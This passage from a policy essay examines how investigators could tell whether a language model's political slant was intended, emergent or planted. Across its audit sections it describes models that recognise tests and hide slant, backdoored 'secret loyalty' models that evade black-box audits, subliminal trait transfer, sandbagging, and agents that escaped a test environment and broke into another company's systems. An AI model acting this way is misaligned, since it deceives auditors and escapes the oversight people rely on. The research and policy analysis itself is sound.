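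A legal duty is good evidence of purpose for the subjects it covers, so intent is easier to establish for DeepSeek's refusals than for anything in the other three cases. The duty is weak evidence on other subjects, where a pro-Chinese answer may be unintended. The preference for China that Bladon and Bent measured in Alibaba's Qwen, for instance, may have come from state media in the training text or from post-training for other purposes.

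### The records that would matter most

In the Gmail, Gemini and Grok cases, the companies held most of the missing evidence. Five kinds of record would help most in a dispute about a language model.

| Record | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Model specification (the developer's rules for how a model should behave) | The behaviour that the developer says it wants | The developer may have written it for the public |
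| Guidelines for raters | Which answers training rewarded | Raters may not have followed them |
| Rules for filtering training text | Which text the developer removed, and on what grounds | Neutral wording can mask a political aim |
| Change logs | Who changed what, when, and with whose approval | They often leave out the reason |
| Internal evaluations | What the developer knew before release, and which alternatives it rejected | Knowledge of a slant is not a wish for it |

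Change logs would have been the most useful records in two of the cases. A log for October 2022 could have shown whether Google altered its filter in response to the RNC's lawsuit, and xAI's internal log for May 2025 would show who wrote the instruction about South Africa. For Gemini, the internal evaluations matter more, because nobody disputes that Google tuned the model, only what Google knew about the results. US agencies can request some of these records under memorandum M-26-04, though the memorandum does not list the guidelines for raters.

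A published specification deserves particular caution because it is the easiest of these records to obtain. It sets out what a developer wants the public, customers and regulators to believe about its aims. Those may also be its real aims, but the document cannot prove it, because a company that secretly wanted a slant would also promise neutrality. By contrast, an instruction in a specification to favour one side is strong evidence of intent, since few companies would invent such a rule about themselves.

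Sincere specifications can also mislead. Training may fail to produce the behaviour they describe, as when Gab's conservative chatbot Arya gave mostly left-leaning arguments. Slant may enter when staff turn general principles into instructions for raters. The specification may also be newer than the model. A rule that the developer published after a complaint is weak evidence of what its staff wanted when they trained the model a year earlier.

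An investigator can check a developer's specification against its internal records. If the developer promised equal help for both sides, its guidelines should tell raters to reward equal help, and its evaluations should measure it. A developer that never measured a property it advertised may not have cared much about it. If the evaluations did find a gap, the change logs should record an attempt to close it or a reason for leaving it. A departure from the developer's published rule is also easier to prove than the departures from normal practice that the Supreme Court looked for in *Arlington Heights*, because the rule is already in writing.

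## How much can be inferred from outputs alone?

Investigators rarely get the kind of internal records that could have settled the Gmail and Grok disputes. Most have only a model's answers. They can use those answers to detect a political slant and measure it precisely, but the answers are much weaker evidence of why the slant exists.

### Why more prompts do not reveal the cause

Outputs alone cannot always show whether a slant was intended. Suppose two developers train assistants on the same text with the same code, random seed and raters, but the first chose the raters for their accuracy and the second for their politics. If the raters give both developers the same ratings, the assistants will have identical parameters and answer every prompt alike, even though the slant is emergent in the first and intended in the second.

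The central limit on inference from outputs is that no number of prompts can distinguish an intended process from an emergent one if both would produce every answer to every prompt with the same probability. In the running example, an auditor could send 100 times as many requests and measure the gap between the assistant's 12% and 4% refusal rates to within a fraction of a percentage point, but would be as uncertain about the cause as before. Examining the weights would not help either in this case, because the two assistants differ only in their developers' reasons.

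An experiment on much simpler systems shows a similar contrast. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained about 3,000 small classifiers and trained other programs, called probes, to audit them. In one task, the probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries improved the estimate considerably, while access to the classifier's internal activity added little. In another task, the probe tried to detect when a developer had secretly answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. A probe given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it made, but it improved with access to the classifier's raw scores and internal activity.

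Faking an answer differs from having a political purpose, and each classifier used only five input features. But the results fit the general point that enough outputs will reveal a gap between two groups, because the gap is a property of the outputs, but may not show how an answer was produced.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Real causes rarely match as perfectly as those of the two identical assistants, so outputs usually carry some information about intent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much:

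odds of intent after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if intended ÷ probability of the evidence if emergent).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, as with the identical assistants.

Suppose an investigator ignores planted slant for now and starts with a 20% probability that the slant in the running example was intended (odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25). The investigator judges that refusals like these have a probability of 0.8 if the developer intended a slant and 0.5 if the slant is emergent. The first figure is below 1 because a developer may fail to get the slant it wants.

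1. The outputs change the odds to 0.25 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.4. The probability of intent is then 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%.
2. The investigator finds an internal instruction that is 20 times likelier if the slant was intended. The odds become 0.4 × 20 = 8, and the probability is 8 ÷ 9, or about 89%.

The ratio for the instruction is 20 rather than 1,000 because most instructions are ambiguous. A note telling raters to be strict with essays "hostile to immigrants" could reflect a political aim or an ordinary policy against abuse.

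The result also depends on the starting probability, or prior.

| Prior probability of intent | After the outputs | After the outputs and the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 63% |
| 20% | 29% | 89% |
| 50% | 62% | 97% |

After seeing the outputs, a trusting observer who started with a 5% probability of intent and a suspicious one who started with 50% still disagree about whether intent is more likely than not. The instruction raises both estimates above 50%, the threshold in an ordinary civil case. An ensemble of models can help estimate the 0.5 by showing how often ordinary choices produce such a gap. Nobody has reliable figures on how often developers intend a slant, so the prior is partly guesswork. An investigator should therefore report the likelihood ratio separately and let readers apply their own prior.

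Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the slant was intended. The instruction must still be 20 times as likely if the slant was intended as if it was not, even after the investigator has taken the outputs into account. Repeated audits of one model clearly violate this assumption. An investigator who treated ten similar audits as independent would multiply by 1.6 ten times and reach a 96% probability of intent, even though the last nine audits added almost no evidence about the cause.

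Failing to find an instruction is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a search of the developer's files would find one 40% of the time if the slant was intended and 2% of the time if it was emergent. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.61, and lowers the probability of intent only from 29% to 20%.

### Output patterns that carry some weight

Outputs alone would need a likelihood ratio of more than 4 to raise a 20% prior that the slant was intended above 50%. A general lean to the left is unlikely to reach that, because so many models share it. Some rarer patterns might, although each has a possible innocent explanation.

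A slant limited to the owner's interests stands out because web text and toxicity filters usually affect many subjects at once. For example, an assistant might treat both sides fairly on taxes and abortion but write weak essays in favour of a bill that would regulate its developer. This slant could still arise unintentionally, since much of the training text about the bill may have come from industry lobbyists and the company's own press releases. A model that can identify its developer may also match its answers to its owner's views without being instructed to, as xAI said of Grok 4.

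If a slant appears abruptly, something must have changed, since a model's parameters do not drift by themselves. If the refusal gap jumps from one percentage point to eight overnight, the developer may have added a political instruction, released a new version, or recalibrated a filter after a wave of spam. The jump is more suspicious if it follows an event that gave the developer a political motive and if the assistant's behaviour on other subjects stayed the same.

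Canned wording suggests a written rule or a separate filter, because a model that composes its own refusals normally varies them. But post-training can also reduce a model's answers to a stock phrase without anyone intending it, as it did with Olmo 3's monarch butterflies.

Differences between languages are harder to interpret. An assistant that criticises a government in English but not in that country's main language may be following instructions for one market, or it may have learned from text in that language that includes a lot of state media. An auditor can ask the same question in the same language from two countries. If the answers differ consistently, training text is a poor explanation, because the model's parameters are the same in both places. The company has probably added something that depends on location, perhaps only to comply with a local law.

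### When a model recognises the test

An audit can also miss a slant if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models often recognised an obvious fairness test, and evaluators of other risks have the same concern. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the behavioural tests were, since the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) concludes more generally that if capable models can recognise tests and suppress bad behaviour, an absence of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of reliability.

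A political audit could greatly understate an assistant's slant if the assistant recognises some of the requests as tests. Suppose its true gap between the two sides is eight points, but it recognises 60% of the auditor's requests as tests and treats both sides equally in those cases. The measured gap would be 3.2 points. With 400 pairs and a standard error of about two points, the auditor could not rule out chance as the explanation.

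A difference between test behaviour and ordinary behaviour can arise without any attempt to deceive, even though it would look like one. A developer that trains its assistant on published audit questions, hoping to make it fairer, may teach it to be fair only when a request resembles those questions. A developer that wanted to pass audits while keeping a slant could train its assistant the same way. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* recommends training probes on the model's internal activity to find out whether that activity carries information about being tested. Such evidence could give an auditor reason to distrust a clean result, but it would not show why the model had learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

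### Planted slant as a third possibility

The calculation above covered only intended and emergent slant. Leaving out planted slant can badly mislead an investigator when outsiders would want the pattern in question. Suppose an assistant favours one foreign government on a few narrow subjects, and that this pattern has a probability of 0.10 if the developer intended a slant, 0.01 if the slant is emergent and 0.40 if somebody planted it.

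| Explanation | Prior | Prior × probability of the pattern | Probability after seeing the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 20% | 0.0200 | 42% |
| Emergent | 75% | 0.0075 | 16% |
| Planted | 5% | 0.0200 | 42% |

An investigator who overlooked planting and assigned the remaining 80% to emergent slant would put the probability of intent at 71%. Narrowness is therefore good evidence that *somebody* wanted the lean, but weaker evidence that the developer did.

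### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. If the teacher has a political slant, removing political text from its output may not be enough to keep the student from acquiring that slant, as Cloud and colleagues found in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. The output never mentioned the animal, but a student trained on it sometimes began to prefer the same animal and could even answer with cat puns. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

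The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in two small open models. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student came from different base models, so it is more likely to pass a political lean between versions of one company's model than between competitors' models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small number of added ones. If that is right, developers who retrain all of a model's parameters have less reason to worry.

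A preference for cats is also very different from a position on immigration. But if political leans do pass between models in this way, a developer could give its assistant a slant without knowing it, and someone who read every training example would find nothing political. A developer that wanted to mask a deliberate slant could use the same method. An investigator should therefore ask not only what the training examples contain, but also which model generated them and under what instructions.

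### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Since 2025, researchers have tested auditing methods by training models to have a hidden objective or habit and asking investigators to find it. Unlike real disputes, these experiments have a known answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of the Llama 3.3 model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two of the behaviours were political: a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about laws regulating AI. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their behaviours. An investigating program run by a language model then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

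With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by generating many varied openings and having the model continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Many commercial services do not allow this, so an outsider with only a chat window can expect a rate closer to 35.5%. Success also depended heavily on the training method. The average rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

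In one version of the model, the investigating program found the scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 attempts by chat, but in 15 of 16 with the best prompting tools. The lean appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation, so general questions about politics mostly missed it.

Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Goyal and colleagues' probes needed internal activity to detect faked answers, but those probes had been trained on labelled examples of honest and faked answers, while the investigating program was not told what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the program often failed to use helpful evidence or followed false leads. Goyal and colleagues observed a related weakness when they trained probes to detect lies by language models. With full access, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of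 lie they had been trained on, where guessing gives 0.5, but averaged 0.67 on new kinds.

Access to training data appears to be more valuable than access to outputs alone. In an auditing game run by Samuel Marks and others in 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only send prompts did not. In the later *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the hidden behaviour was deliberate underperformance on tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that prompts were not enough to identify it. That game had only ten models and one team of auditors, so it cannot give a reliable success rate.

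In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report the experiment closest to planted political slant. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. In other conversations the models behaved normally. Fixed sets of audit prompts never exposed the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician it favoured, and even then each method usually failed. Screening the training data worked better. A language model that rated samples for suspicious content picked out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though it made more mistakes as that share fell.

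Knowing what to look for can also produce false positives. When Lamerton and Roger gave an auditing program both the politician's name and the circumstances that triggered the behaviour, models that had not been trained to be loyal sometimes looked loyal too. A critic who suspects an assistant of favouring one politician should repeat the questions with other politicians' names, and on other assistants, before treating the answers as confirmation.

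All these experiments measure how often auditors find a behaviour. They don't test whether auditors can work out why it is there, because the researchers put it there themselves. An auditor who found the preference for Russia in a commercial model would still have to decide whether the developer intended it, the model picked it up from Russian news sites or an outsider planted it. The models in these experiments may also have been easier to audit than ordinary ones because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, a single narrow behaviour that was deliberately trained can leave clearer internal traces than one that emerges diffusely.

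### What each level of access adds

For the refusals in the running example, an investigator could have four levels of access, each including the ones above it.

| Access | What it could show about the 12% and 4% | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The size of the gap, and the topics and wordings that produce it | Almost everything about the cause |
| Weights, including earlier checkpoints | Whether the gap exists without the system prompt and outside filters, and at which stage it appeared | Which data or labels produced it |
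| Training data | Whether raters' labels were skewed, and whether somebody planted text | Why the developer chose those raters and sources |
| Internal records | Who made each choice, what they knew and which reasons they gave | Reasons that nobody wrote down or that people misstated |

Weights and training data can narrow down the cause. Only the records bear directly on purpose, and developers are least willing to share them.

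Investigators who are given some access to an AI system may still have too little. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

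### Do embedded evaluators look for political slant?

Since that incident, both Anthropic and OpenAI have invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this practice because tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise earlier in development, and because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Both arguments apply to political slant, since investigators need to know when it arose and how the people responsible made their decisions.

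In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have workspace and equipment at the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the conclusions.

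METR's first published assessment under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators state that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An investigation of political motives would probably face both problems, because internal messages are sensitive and often ambiguous.

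OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, announcing assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Evaluators may see earlier versions of models, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on what each assessment needs, according to the announcement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week pilot does not provide access comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx criticises the programme's narrow scope and points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to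 deepen the relationships over time.

None of the assignments in these announcements is about political slant. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

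These assessments could still come across a planted slant, because a model that secretly served an outsider would be working against its developer. They are much less likely to expose a slant the developer intended, because Apollo Research is checking whether models act against their developers' intentions, and a model with such a slant follows them. An assessment of political slant would have to examine the developer's aims as well as whether the model conforms to them.

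To extend the programmes to cover this, evaluators would need the guidelines for raters and the messages in which staff compared alternatives, along with some expertise in politics and the law of evidence. They would also need to publish what they learned about people's reasons. Mowshowitz reports that, under its current terms, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently.

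### What a rule against intent rewards

A rule that punishes only intended slant discourages developers from keeping written records, as well as from testing their models for political slant. If staff settle sensitive questions by telephone, an investigator will have no written record of those discussions.

The earlier calculation shows how effective avoiding written records can be. A search that would find an instruction 40% of the time in a company with normal records might find it only 5% of the time if staff avoided putting it in writing. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of intent only from 29% to 28%, and the developer would win.

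Existing law does little to discourage this. American courts can penalise a company for destroying records it had a duty to keep for a lawsuit, but that duty does not generally require it to create records. Courts also sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but under *Feeney*, knowledge would still not prove purpose.

Developers also have reasons to keep records. Engineers need change logs and test results to repair their models, and a developer with good records can show that a slant was a by-product. These benefits are greatest for developers who expect their records to look innocent. A developer that suspects otherwise has more to gain from not keeping records, so a rule based only on intent may be easiest to enforce against careful, open companies.

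### A duty to measure, justify and disclose

An alternative is to require developers to address slant whatever its cause. This duty could be modeled on the structure of a disparate-impact claim.

1. Before each major release, the developer measures how its assistant treats both sides on a published set of paired requests, including some that the developer has not seen in advance.
2. If a difference exceeds a set size, the developer explains what causes it, as far as it can tell, and why it has not adopted a less slanted alternative.
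3. The developer publishes the rates for each side, the baseline it used and its explanation, and updates them after significant changes.

The developer in the running example would publish its 12% and 4% refusal rates. It might then relabel the posts that trained its toxicity filter, or explain that every filter it tried with a smaller gap let through more abuse. Nobody would first have to establish whether the developer intended the gap. Outsiders could check much of the report themselves, because measuring a gap mainly requires enough prompts rather than privileged access.

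The direct cost of measurement is modest for a large company, even with 6,400 pairs of requests. The number of pairs grows quickly if the developer has to report on several languages, products and kinds of slant, and the added cost would be harder for small developers to bear. Applying the requirement only above a certain number of users could exempt most of them. Finding the cause of a gap can cost far more than measuring it, so a rule should accept "unknown" as an honest explanation if the developer describes what it has tried.

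More seriously, developers would start to aim for the published number. They could train on the test questions, or make an assistant hedge every political essay until both sides received equally poor help. Keeping some questions secret and reporting helpfulness for each side would reduce this. A developer might also make accurate answers less accurate to equalise its results, which is the FTC's complaint about state laws on discriminatory outcomes. Allowing accuracy as a justification would address that, but somebody would have to decide whether each justification was good enough.

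That decision raises the same objection that digital-rights groups made to the FTC's proposal, that officials would have to judge viewpoints. Developers could also challenge compulsory disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Developers could argue that a duty to justify political slant likewise forces them to take a position on controversial subjects.

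The three parts of the duty differ in how vulnerable they are. Refusal rates on a published set of requests are close to plain facts, and a developer can report them without conceding that a difference between them is unfair. Requiring the developer to explain the difference comes closer to compelling an opinion. A cautious legislature could therefore require only the measurements from large developers. It could leave explanations voluntary for products sold to the public but make them a condition of federal contracts, since the government has more freedom as a buyer.

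Measurement alone would still help an inquiry into intent. A developer that has published a gap can no longer claim not to know about it, just as a developer can't after receiving a notice under GSA's draft clause. This could discourage honest testing, so the rule should state that a measured gap does not by itself prove purpose. Penalties for intended slant could remain, and investigators would have test results from before the dispute instead of having to rely only on what the developer chose to record.
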